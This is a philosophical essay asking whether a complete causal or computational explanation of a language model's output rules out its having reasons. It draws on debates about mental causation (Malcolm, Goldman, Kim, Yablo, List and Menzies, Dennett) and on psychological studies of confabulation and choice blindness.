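The view that explanations by reasons are causal remained dominant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it has never been the only one. Some philosophers hold that we have explained an action once we show how the person's reasons made it intelligible to them. Others emphasise the purpose or intention with which an action is done, and doubt that we can restate this as a claim that reasons causally guide behaviour. Stueber (2019) reports in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes* that the long failure to solve the problem of deviant causal chains has revived such views.

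The climber example gives these philosophers a good argument. We naturally say that the climber did not let go *in order to* be rid of the weight. That seems enough to describe what is missing, and it does not mention any further link in the causal chain. If purpose is a basic notion, looking for the right kind of cause is a mistake.

They still have to say what distinguishes the poisoner's two motives. They could point to what the poisoner would have done in other circumstances. If he would have gone ahead even if Charles had fully recovered the day before, his motive was probably not mercy. But we usually find out what caused something in the same way, so a follower of Davidson can accept the test and ask why it isn't a test for causes. Davidson's position seems stronger here, although he has no answer to the climber example.

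Stueber agrees with Davidson that reasons must be causes, but thinks that no local feature of the causal chain determines whether they cause an action in the right way. On his view, a belief and a desire count as someone's reasons only because of how they fit with the rest of that person's mind. If so, an investigator who examined only the links between the climber's thought and his fingers might never find the difference between a reason and a mere cause.

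For premise 3, it does not matter much who is right, because on either view a thought can have both a complete causal explanation and a reason. If reasons are causes, a causal explanation of a thought may include the reasons for it. If they are not, we answer different questions when we give a thought's reasons and when we give its causes. The two views differ more in what they imply about evidence. If Davidson is right, good reasons in a model's chain of thought show very little until we know whether they produced the answer.

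### If human reasoning is not mechanical

Some philosophers still think Lewis was right. In their best arguments, they accept that one event can have several explanations, but deny that this helps when one explanation is purely physical and the other appeals to reasons.

Reppert distinguishes two ways explanations at different levels can both be true. Sometimes the physical structure guarantees the higher-level description. We can describe the position of every brick without using the word "wall", but if the bricks are in those positions, there is a wall. In other cases the higher-level description depends on convention. A slip of paper is money because people treat it as money, and a penny can replace a lost chess pawn because the players agree to it.

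Reppert argues that human reasoning fits neither model. It cannot depend on convention, because only creatures that can already think can set up conventions. It cannot be a matter of structure either, because premises are connected to conclusions by necessity, while physical states are connected only contingently. He does not count computers as counterexamples, because he thinks they depend on convention. He quotes William Hasker's remark that a computer is no more an independent source of rational thought than a television set is of news.

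The point about convention is convincing, but the point about structure is less so. The program that adds by carrying digits need not have been built, and perhaps only convention makes a certain pattern of voltages stand for 7. But given how the program works, setting its carry to 0 changes its answer from 85 to 75, and convention doesn't cause that change. A contingent structure can therefore reliably follow a necessary relation. Reppert would presumably reply that the program follows the relation without seeing that it holds. That may be so, but this objection is close to Brewer's demand for understanding, and it does not show that a thought with a physical cause cannot also have a reason.

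In *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, Taliaferro (2025) cites Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates is in prison awaiting execution. Socrates objects that explaining why he is sitting there by describing his bones and sinews leaves out the real cause, which is that he judged it right to stay and accept the penalty. Taliaferro makes the same objection to Anscombe. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, and someone asked for the smallest one may answer "6" because they worked out that 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Taliaferro says that a causal explanation that omits this reasoning leaves out the central part.

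Peter van Inwagen has objected that principles of logic are abstract objects, which do not influence anything. Taliaferro grants this and replies that the person's grasp of the principle has the influence. He and Davidson both count reasoning among the causes, but they disagree about whether it could be a physical cause. Taliaferro argues that searching the brain never reveals conscious thinking, and that finding brain processes which accompany thoughts does not show that the processes are the thoughts. If he is right, a purely physical explanation of a human inference is never complete.

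In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) applies this tradition to language models. Menuge accepts that a model can learn modus ponens from text. But if the text had been full of a common fallacy (inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B"), the same training would have taught the model the fallacy instead. Menuge therefore compares the model to a broken clock that happens to show the right time. A logic student who has followed a proof that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood would keep the rule despite months of exposure to bad arguments, while a model retrained on bad arguments would soon lose it.

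These comparisons are not entirely fair. A broken clock always shows the same time, but people use modus ponens partly because it works, so a model trained on their writing does not learn it by accident. Retraining changes the model's weights, which is more like altering the student's brain than giving the student bad arguments to read.

Menuge's broader argument is that the laws of logic are not in space or time, so no physical object can interact with them, and insight into them requires something immaterial. This argument does not depend on how developers train models. Menuge says these limits seem to apply to any purely physical adaptive system, including brains.

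### What a naturalist can say

The anti-naturalist position is consistent. An anti-naturalist can accept premise 3 on the wide reading, say that computation fully explains what a model writes, and deny that any physical process fully explains what people think. It follows that people can reason and models cannot. But this position commits them to something in human thought beyond the physical workings of the brain.

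On this view, though, the conclusion that language models do not reason hardly depends on next-token prediction. The same would be true of a theorem prover that applied explicit rules of logic, and of a perfect simulation of a human brain. If Menuge is right, we could have known before anyone built a language model that it would not reason.

Most people who use the dismissal probably do not want to rest it on an immaterial mind. If they are naturalists who think that physical events in the brain fully explain human thought, the wide reading implies that people do not reason either. This holds even though engineers know how language models generate text and nobody has written out the full explanation of a single human thought, because premise 3 is about whether an output has such an explanation, not whether anyone knows it.

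A few naturalists come close to accepting this consequence. Taliaferro quotes Alex Rosenberg, who holds that we are "even tricked into thinking" that our conscious thoughts bring about our behaviour. Someone could hold that view and also dismiss the claim that models reason, but would then have no grounds for contrasting models with people. Rosenberg's critics add that he appears to be offering reasons for his view, which is the same complaint Lewis made about naturalism.

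Højer and Floridi and colleagues all contrast models with genuine reasoners. A naturalist who accepts this contrast needs the narrow reading of premise 3, on which next-token computation excludes reasons but brain activity does not. Brain activity is also physical and also made of small steps that are not themselves rational, so neither feature can be the difference. Floridi and colleagues propose that the difference is models' reliance on learned associations. But people learn associations too, so the proposal works only if models have nothing else and association can never amount to inference.

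## If the mechanism suffices, what is left for reasons to explain?

Anscombe thought that the causes of a belief and the reasons for it answer different questions, and Davidson thought that reasons are among the causes. Both views face the worry that if the activity in someone's brain was enough to produce a thought, it seems the thought would have occurred whatever the person's reasons were, so the reasons did nothing. This is the best argument for premise 3, and the philosopher Norman Malcolm gave the classic version of it.

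### The man on the ladder

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Malcolm imagines a man climbing a ladder to get his hat off a roof, and asks what would follow if a future neuroscience could fully explain the man's movements. The laws of this neuroscience would have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", with no terms for wishes or intentions. Anyone who knew the laws and the states of the man's nervous system could deduce every movement he made.

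Malcolm argues that the man's intention would then have had nothing to do with his climb:

1. The man's neural states were sufficient for his movements.
2. He would therefore have moved in exactly the same way without any intention of getting his hat.
3. One thing causes another only if the other would not have happened without it.

Therefore the intention did not cause the movements.

Malcolm accepts that an event can have several sufficient causes at once. But the imagined theory covers every movement that no outside force produces, so he thinks no movement would depend on an intention.

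He compares the case to a door. A man turns the knob and the door opens, but we then learn that a hidden electric device, unconnected to the knob, opened it at that moment. We can no longer say that the man opened the door. If another device turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. He may insist that he at least moved his hand, but he loses that claim too if a neuroscientist fully explains the movement.

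Malcolm notices that the last case is different. The devices bypassed things the man did that would normally have opened the door or turned the knob, but he doesn't normally do anything else in order to move his hand. This seems to weaken the comparison, because nerve impulses are the usual way of moving a hand, while the hidden device replaced the usual way of opening a door.

Some philosophers reply, much as Anscombe did to Lewis, that the two explanations have different subjects. The man's purpose explains his action, and his neurons explain the movements of his limbs. Malcolm answers that both still explain the same climb. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* defends the reply by arguing that a sufficient cause excludes only its competitors, meaning things that could intelligibly have produced the effect instead. An intention is not a competitor, because nobody can make sense of an intention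 that contracts a muscle without any physical process. However, Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, find that none of the standard versions of the idea that the explanations have different subjects is entirely successful.

The reply is also hard to use in defence of the claim that language models reason. Its defender would have to say that computation explains why the characters "85" appeared, while reasons explain why the model *answered* 85. A sceptic will deny that the model performed any act of answering.

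Malcolm thought neuroscience could not show that people's wants fail to lead to action. If a man wants his hat, believes he must climb a ladder to get it, and nothing deters or prevents him, he will climb. If he doesn't, he didn't really want the hat. Since this follows from what "want" means, no experiment could refute it. On Malcolm's view, a complete neuroscience could at most show that nobody has wants, beliefs or intentions. But asserting something is an intentional act, so if the theory were true, nobody could assert it. Lewis had made a similar objection to naturalism.

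Malcolm called the result a "harsh, and perhaps insoluble, antinomy" but did not conclude that the theory must be false. In a postscript he admitted that he had not proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible. He thought others shared his feeling that sounds stop seeming like speech when we imagine that neural events are causing them, especially if we imagine a technician controlling those events. He wondered whether a misleading analogy caused this feeling. Learning how a language model generates text can have the same effect on a reader, and that reaction may be no better as evidence that the model doesn't reason.

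### Goldman's reply

Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that a desire can be necessary for an action even when a neural state is sufficient for it. He accepted that a desire causes an action only if the action would not have happened without the desire, except in cases where two causes would each have been enough.

The two claims are easy to confuse. Being born in Paris is sufficient for being born in France, but being born in Europe is still necessary. These are compatible because nobody can be born in Paris without being born in Europe. Likewise, perhaps the man could not have been in that neural state without wanting his hat. If so, without the desire he would have been in a different neural state and might have stayed on the ground.

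Step 2 of Malcolm's argument therefore does not follow from step 1. It also requires that we can take away the man's intention and leave his brain exactly as it was. That may be impossible, just as we can't take away a traffic jam and leave every car where it is.

If adding 47 and 38 was part of a language model's computation, then a model that had not added them would have computed something else and might have given a different answer. So it would be the same mistake to argue that, because the computation was sufficient for the output "85", the model would have produced "85" whether or not it had added.

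Malcolm had anticipated this kind of reply. One way to tie the intention to the brain state is to say that they are the same thing. He thought this was meaningless, because we would have to find out whether an intention is located in someone's brain. Another is to say that the brain state causes both the intention and the climb, and that the intention causes nothing. Malcolm objected that we could then conceive of everyone always doing the opposite of what they intended.

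That second possibility shows that Goldman's reply leaves open whether a desire is a cause. When air pressure falls, a barometer falls and a storm may follow. It may be true that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, but the barometer doesn't cause storms. To show that a desire is a cause, and not just a sign like the barometer's fall, we need to know how the desire is related to the brain state.

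### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

In *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (reprinted in 1993), Jaegwon Kim reopened the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman. He defended the principle of explanatory exclusion, that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation" (quoted from the abstract of the Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, 1990).

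In a passage that the blog post *quote of day* (2011) reproduces, Kim argues that if a desire and a neural event both seem to cause an action, we have to think of the desire's power to cause it as dependent on that of the neural event. So he agrees with Goldman that an action can have both a purposive and a neural explanation, but denies that each could be complete and independent of the other.

There are several ways in which two explanations of one event can both be true.

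An explanation by reasons and a mechanistic explanation may cite the same cause. "Lightning burned down the barn" and "an electrical discharge burned down the barn" do not compete, because the lightning is the discharge. If the man's desire is a state of his brain, the two explanations in his case are related in the same way. For a language model, this would mean that accepting a premise is having certain activations. The weights are a worse candidate than the activations because they stay the same from one question to the next, while a model's reasons should vary with what it is asked.

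An explanation that cites a model's reasons may depend on the mechanistic one. The air pressure in a tyre holds up a car, and that pressure depends on the motion of the air molecules. A model's reasons could depend on its computation in the same way. Two copies with the same weights, input and random draws would then have the same reasons, if any, for their answers.

Two causes can also each be only part of the explanation, as when two people push a car that neither could move alone. The prompt and the weights are partial causes of a model's output in this way, but premise 2 counts both as part of the computation. If a reason were another partial cause, it would have to come from outside the computation, and the computation would then not be a complete explanation.

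The remaining possibility is overdetermination, in which each of two causes would have been enough without the other. The usual example is a man hit at the same moment by two bullets, either of which would have killed him. It is hard to believe that two such causes are present whenever anyone acts for a reason. For a model, overdetermination would mean that the reasons would have put "85" on the screen even if the computation had broken down.

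Someone who thinks that language models reason can say that a model's reasons are identical to parts of its computation, or that they depend on that computation, without appealing to partial causes or overdetermination. Kim's principle allows both views because it excludes only independent explanations. Premise 3 excludes reasons altogether, so it does not follow from the principle.

It is also unclear what counts as a complete and independent explanation. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* criticizes Kim's arguments for relying on this idea when he admits he has no account of it.

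Kim also had a stronger principle, about causes rather than explanations. It relies on supervenience. Mental properties supervene on physical ones if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies formulate the principle as the claim that if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it can cause that effect. This principle does threaten reasons that depend on a mechanism. If the man's intention supervenes on a neural property that suffices for his climbing, then either the intention is that property or it doesn't cause his climbing.

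Many philosophers find it implausible that an intention is identical to a pattern of neural activity, because different patterns could realise the same intention. Similarly, two language models with different weights might both represent that a lamp is on, using quite different activations. In that case, representing that the lamp is on could not be the same property as having either model's pattern of activations.

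### The pigeon and the scarlet patch

Yablo introduces the exclusion principle in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* with the example of a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel. At dawn, twelve-year-old Douglas points at his town and orders everyone to wake up. Lights come on, clocks ring and the sun rises as he gives the orders, but not because of them. The courthouse clock, for example, would have struck anyway because of its gears. The principle seems to explain why Douglas's orders are irrelevant. But it also implies that his decision to point does not move his finger, because events in his nervous system already guarantee the movement.

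In Yablo's best-known example, as retold in *determining the mental to physical relationship*, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's being scarlet is sufficient for her to peck. Being scarlet is not the same property as being red, since crimson things are red too. The exclusion principle therefore implies that the patch's redness is irrelevant to her pecking. This is clearly wrong, because she has learned to respond to red.

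Yablo explains the mistake by asking what would have happened if the patch had been red but not scarlet. Sophie would still have pecked, so in his terms red "screens off" scarlet from the pecking. He thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to produce it and nothing unnecessary. Scarlet includes an unnecessary detail, the exact shade of red. Similarly, if someone in pain would still have winced had their brain realised the pain slightly differently, the pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the exact brain state.

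One objection is that minds and brains are not related in the way red and scarlet are. A patch cannot be scarlet and crimson all over at once, but *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the physical properties underlying a mental state do not exclude each other in this way. That would be a serious problem for Yablo's theory of how the mental and the physical are related. But we don't need that theory to ask what would have happened if the patch had been a different shade.

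### Testing what makes the difference

List and Menzies turn the idea into a general test. A property F makes a difference to a property G if both of these are true:

(i) F is present □→ G is present

(ii) F is absent □→ G is absent

The symbol □→ means roughly "if this were so, that would be so". Each condition covers a range of situations similar to the actual one, such as those in which the pigeon has had the same training.

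In their example, a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more but not at smaller doses, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "The patient took at least 150 mg" meets both conditions. "The patient took exactly 150 mg" is too specific and fails condition (ii), because a patient who took 200 mg would also have recovered. "The patient took more than 50 mg" is too vague and fails condition (i), because 100 mg would not have cured the patient.

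Malcolm's own requirement was very similar. He said that a cause must be something without which the effect would not have happened. The man's intention may well meet this requirement, but his exact neural state probably doesn't, because he would still have wanted his hat and climbed the ladder if a few neurons had fired a millisecond later.

List and Menzies apply the test to an experiment that the philosopher James Woodward had discussed. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From these recordings, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with about one in eight for guessing. The neurons' rate of firing encoded the intention, and very different sequences of firing can have the same rate. If a monkey reached for a piece of fruit,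 it would have had the same intention and made the same reach had the neurons fired in a different sequence at the same rate. With a different intention, it would have reached elsewhere. So the intention, rather than the exact sequence, makes the difference to the reach.

Here a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim feared. List and Menzies show that this happens when the effect does not depend on how the higher-level state is realised. When the effect does depend on this, both levels make a difference and neither excludes the other. Whether the exclusion principle holds therefore depends on the particular system, so nobody can establish it by philosophical argument alone.

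*Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (Woodward 2008) discusses the exclusion argument using an interventionist approach, which treats causes as things we could in principle change in order to change their effects. This suggests an experiment in which an investigator first changes the higher-level state to see whether the effect changes, then changes only how that state is realised to see whether the effect stays the same.

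We can apply this test to the program that adds 47 and 38 by carrying digits. Suppose its machine treats any voltage above 2 volts as a carry of 1 and any voltage below 1 volt as a carry of 0, and the voltage is 3.2 volts during this sum. Lowering it to 2.9 changes how the carry is realised but not its value, so the answer is still 85. Lowering it to 0.4 changes the carry to 0, and the answer becomes 75. The answer therefore depends on the carry being 1, but not on the voltage being exactly 3.2. The test can also show that a higher-level explanation is false, such as the claim that the lookup table carries digits.

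For a language model, the higher-level state would be its supposed reason. Suppose a model reads that a room is lit whenever its lamp is on, and that the lamp is on, and concludes that the room is lit. An investigator could look for activations that represent the lamp as on and change them to represent it as off. If the model still concluded that the room was lit, the supposed reason would seem to have no effect on the conclusion. The investigator could also replace the original activations with others that represent the lamp as on, perhaps taken from a differently worded prompt. If the conclusion stayed the same, it would not matter which of these activations represented the lamp as on. If the conclusion changed, details unrelated to the lamp would also be affecting it.

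The test also applies to the explanations sceptics prefer. "The model predicts the next token" fails condition (i) as an explanation of why a model answered "85", because many models that predict the next token would have answered something else. A complete list of the model's activations probably fails condition (ii), because tiny changes to them would leave the answer unchanged. The first explanation is too broad, like "more than 50 mg", and the second is too specific, like "exactly 150 mg". An explanation that passes has to fall between these, at a level where the carrying program and the table differ.

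Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give a more modest defence of higher-level explanations. Suppose someone heats water in a sealed glass flask until the flask cracks. One molecule struck the glass and broke a bond. The water's temperature did not itself break the bond, but it ensured that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, and they call an explanation that cites it a program explanation. Such an explanation shows that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed, which the molecule's history does not show. On this view, a reason could explain a thought by ensuring that some suitable physical process would produce it, even though the physical process alone causes the thought.

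### Kim's side of the dispute

Kim thought this last concession went too far. According to *Non Reductionism and Explanatory Exclusion* (2001), he held that a causal explanation gives an event's causal history. On this view, if someone drinks because they want water, the desire must cause the drinking, not just be relevant to it in some looser sense. We then have to ask again how the desire is related to the neural state that also causes the drinking.

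Many people share the intuition behind this. Marcus describes imagining the whole physiological process that ends with a woman's hand rising, and writes that "it is hard to find a purchase for her intention". Someone with this intuition can accept every result of the difference-making test and still object that it only identifies which descriptions are useful for predicting and controlling an effect, when we wanted to know what produced it.

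The interventions also can't change a monkey's intention without changing its neurons, so a follower of Kim can attribute every change in its behaviour to the neurons. The best answer is probably the one about the traffic jam. If an intention depends on neurons, it is unreasonable to require that we change the intention while holding all the neurons fixed, because no higher-level cause could meet that requirement.

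*Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* raises a different objection, that anything causally sufficient for an effect is surely one of its causes. If so, List and Menzies are wrong to deny that the exact neural state is a cause of the monkey's reach. But this does not help Kim much, because the intention could also be a cause. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that we should stop treating mental states and their physical realisers as competitors, partly because mental states sometimes cause effects they are not proportional to.

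The dispute about causation is not over, and Kim's concern about what produces an effect is reasonable. But his stronger principle, that a sufficient lower-level cause excludes every distinct higher-level one, is a bad foundation for the dismissal. "Next-token computation" is itself a higher-level description. A developer can run the same model on different makes of chip, where different electrical events carry out the same calculations, and the events on each chip are enough to produce what appears on the screen. If Kim's principle is right, those events exclude the computation as a cause, and premise 2 is false. A defender might reply that on any given occasion the computation simply is the electrical activity, but someone who thinks that models reason can say the same about a model's reasons.

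### Why mechanisms seem to displace reasons

In "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), Daniel Dennett addressed the feeling behind Malcolm's argument. *Tropism and Equivocation* recounts that he began with the widespread belief that once we have a mechanical explanation of someone's movements, any explanation by their purposes is superfluous or even false, and then tried to explain why people believe this.

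Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, we could trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance), rely on what its program is designed to do (the design stance), or work out the best move and expect the computer to make it (the intentional stance). The intentional stance assumes that the computer will do what is rational given its information, and a player can use it without knowing how the program works.

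He illustrated the move between stances with a desk calculator. Someone asks whether it will give 108 for 18 times 6. We do the sum on paper and say yes. He then explains that his wife, who is not a mathematician, designed the machine, and that he wants to know what it *will* do, not what it should do. To answer, we have to study her blueprints without assuming that the design is good or that it is bad. Similarly, explaining something without presupposing that it is rational does not imply that it is irrational.

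Dennett thought that we associate mechanical explanations with failures of reason because we mostly look for them when something has broken. We may open up a calculator that gives a wrong answer, for example, but we rarely ask about its circuits when the answer is right. A physical explanation would still be available when everything worked.

Dennett also considered Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that rational behaviour cannot have sufficient causes. A rational person changes their mind in response to a good argument, and MacIntyre thought this would be impossible if their behaviour had sufficient causes. Dennett replied that having sufficient causes does not make a system rigid. A chess computer's move has sufficient physical causes, but the computer would have moved differently if its opponent had.

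Dennett suggested that discoveries like one about the *Sphex* wasp are what undermine an impression of intelligence. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes inside to check it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. This looks thoughtful, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and checks the burrow again. On one occasion the wasp did this forty times. The experiment makes her seem less intelligent because it shows how little her behaviour responds to circumstances. It would have the same effect if nobody knew anything about her nervous system, and a full account of a more flexible animal's nervous system would not make that animal seem less intelligent at all.

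Dennett said that whether the intentional stance works is a practical matter, which does not depend on whether the thing really has beliefs. Critics have complained that this makes beliefs and desires abstractions that cause nothing. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* replies that an interventionist account can give them real causal power. If so, accurate predictions would not be enough to support the stance, which would also need the kind of experiment that Woodward's approach suggests.

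### The pocket calculator

All these replies work equally well for a pocket calculator. When someone enters 18 × 6, the calculator's electronics completely explain why it displays 108, but it also displays 108 because that is the product of the numbers entered. This arithmetical explanation passes the difference-making test. If the input had been 18 × 7, the display would have shown 126, and if a different chip had done the same multiplication, the display would still have shown 108. Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion does not rule out the arithmetical explanation, because that explanation is not independent of the electronic one.

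Hardly anyone thinks that the calculator has reasons for displaying 108. Charles Taylor gave a similar example of a mechanical dog programmed to chase rabbits. He held that the dog has no purposes because we can explain its movements mechanically. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* agrees that the dog has no purposes, but argues that this is because it is a device and not a subject of experience, and that the existence of a mechanical explanation is irrelevant.

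Other philosophers would say that the calculator lacks something else, such as beliefs or any grasp of why 108 is correct. Whoever is right, an argument that the calculator has no reasons must identify what it lacks, because a complete electronic explanation does not show that anything is missing. The same is true of a language model. Goldman's and Yablo's replies remove an obstacle to explaining the model's outputs by reasons, but they do not show that the model has reasons.

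## When does a causal explanation show that a stated reason was not the real one?

A complete causal explanation of a thought can leave room for reasons, but some causal explanations discredit the reasons people give. If a manager says he hired his nephew because the nephew interviewed best, and we then learn that he had promised the nephew the job a month earlier, we stop believing his explanation. The claim that a language model "only predicts the next token" can sound like the same sort of discovery, which is much of why it seems to show that the model doesn't reason. To judge whether the two cases are alike, we need to know how a cause must be related to someone's reasoning to discredit the reason they give.

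### Carrying out, bypassing and distorting

A teacher reads an essay, finds the argument good but the structure confusing, and gives it a B. A neuroscientist could presumably trace the mark to activity in her brain. But that activity is how she read and judged the essay, so learning about it gives us no reason to doubt her explanation of the mark.

Now suppose she was tired, copied the pupil's mark from last term, and then skimmed the essay for something to write underneath. She gave the essay a B without judging it, so her comment, even if it's fair, isn't the reason for the mark.

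Or she may read the essay properly but be so fond of the pupil that a mediocre argument strikes her as good. Her fondness distorts her reasoning without replacing it, because the argument still affects the mark. She would have given a much worse essay a C. But her explanation leaves out her fondness, which also affected the mark. The irrational causes that Anscombe contrasted with merely non-rational ones can either replace someone's reasoning or distort it. A phobia, for example, may stop someone from looking at the evidence at all, or only make weak evidence look strong.

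Next-token computation does not in itself belong under any of these headings. In the program that adds 47 and 38 by carrying digits, the computation is how the program does the addition. A sceptic who thinks a model's computation bypasses its stated reasons is making a further claim, which needs evidence. Psychologists have spent decades collecting evidence for a similar claim about people.

### Shoppers and stockings

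*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic source, describes a study in which 52 people in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, and said which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

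People also cited causes that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description had increased the passage's emotional impact. Students whose version left it out reported being just as moved.

Another study illustrates distortion. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who disliked him said these features had lowered their opinion of him, but their opinion of him had actually lowered their ratings of the features.

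Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by guessing at plausible causes. They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not measure how often people are wrong in general. They also accepted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

A more damaging criticism is that the shoppers' explanations may have been roughly right. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) suggest that the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each pair to the one before if it was no worse. With identical stockings, this rule always ends at the right-most pair. On this account, position determined the order of the comparisons, but the shoppers were still comparing quality. Newell and Shanks credit the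 argument to Smith and Miller (1978) and compare the shoppers to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

We could test this by putting a visibly torn pair on the right. If shoppers still chose it, position would be bypassing their judgement of quality. If they chose another pair, the rule Newell and Shanks propose would be more plausible. Either way, the original shoppers were wrong to think their pair was better than the others, but they may have been right that they chose it for its quality.

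A commentator on Newell and Shanks adds that when the stockings are identical, people have no good reason for their choice, so any reason they offer is bound to be wrong. Judging introspection by such cases is like judging colour vision by how well it works in the dark. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that we could expect people to introspect only the process.

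### Choice blindness

The stocking study found a pattern across a group, so it could not show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

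People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26% of the switches. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. Raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of switched and unswitched choices. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so those features cannot have been why they made their choice. But a few explanations fitted only the original choice, such as "she smiled" about a photograph of a solemn woman.

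Johansson and colleagues mention the radical possibility that people also make up their explanations of ordinary choices. Because the two sets of explanations are similar, we can't tell a true explanation from an invented one by how fluent or confident it is. But the similarity doesn't establish that people invent their explanations of ordinary choices. And a person who invents an explanation for a choice may still have had a reason for making it.

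Other researchers have found the effect repeatedly, at varying rates:

- Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.
- In a computerised version with 32 people in Singapore, which *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes, people reported 16.9% of 160 switches at once. However, three-quarters of them reported at least one switch either then or when the experimenters later asked whether there had been any problems.
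- *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found that 60 people detected 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones.

The Singapore result suggests that some people notice a switch and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. They reported 56% of the switches at once. When the experimenters later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they picked out 84%, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at switched photographs, a sign of surprise, even in trials where they said nothing. Up to 33 of the 41 had noticed switches without reporting them. Ten people never reported a switch at the time, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

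Johansson's participants may still have missed the switches. The higher rate in the newer experiment, 56% instead of 13%, suggests that its switches were easier to spot. It had eight per person and displayed each photograph for five seconds. Vogel's Lund University thesis also found that people miss false feedback even when experimenters tell them to look for it. But the newer experiment does show that failing to report a switch is poor evidence of failing to notice it. The main lesson still holds, that people can readily produce plausible reasons for a choice they did not make, whether or not they notice the switch. Eight of the ten people who never reported a switch said that they had given reasons for choosing the wrong photograph.

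People can do much better with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the choice blindness experiment, but had an expert interviewer help some participants describe how they had made their choice. Those participants detected 80% of the switches.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices for which people did have reasons. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, then reported how much weight they had given each of nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people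 choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but without such people the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who had seen all of someone's choices judged the weights less accurately than the person who had made them, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

People sometimes invent reasons for their choices, but they often know why they chose as they did. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone believes an explanation they have invented. Catching a person confabulating is not evidence that they never reason. The same should hold for a language model that gives a false account of how it reached an answer.

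### Basing and the counterfactual test

Philosophers use "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. Neta, in *Basing Is Conjuring*, gives the example of So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and believes that it is a Chinese Crested. She remembers that dogs that look like this usually are. Her friend Adede has also just pointed at the dog and called it a Chinese Crested. Adede's word is good evidence, but So-Hyun doesn't trust her about dogs. So-Hyun has two reasons for her belief, but she bases it only on her memory.

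An obvious test is whether the person would have reached the same conclusion without the stated reason. This test works for the teacher who copied last term's mark. She says she gave the essay a B because its structure was confusing, but she would also have given a B to a clearly structured essay.

The test gives the wrong result for So-Hyun. She noticed the dog only because Adede pointed it out, so she would have had no belief about it if Adede had said nothing. Adede's remark helps explain why So-Hyun has this belief, but it isn't one of her reasons for holding it.

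It is better to ask what would happen if the reason were defeated than to look at the belief's history. Suppose So-Hyun learns that she misheard and Adede never called the dog a Chinese Crested. She need not change her mind. If she learns instead that Chinese Cresteds don't usually look like that, she should become less confident. Neta considers defining basing in this way but objects that the definition reverses the order of explanation, since the belief is vulnerable to the loss of a reason *because* So-Hyun based it on that reason. Even if Neta is right, this vulnerability can still be a good test of whether a belief is based on a particular reason.

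But Neta's version is hard to test, because it concerns what it would be rational for So-Hyun to do, and an experimenter can only observe what people actually do. For example, someone may form a belief because of a newspaper report and stubbornly keep it after the paper prints a retraction.

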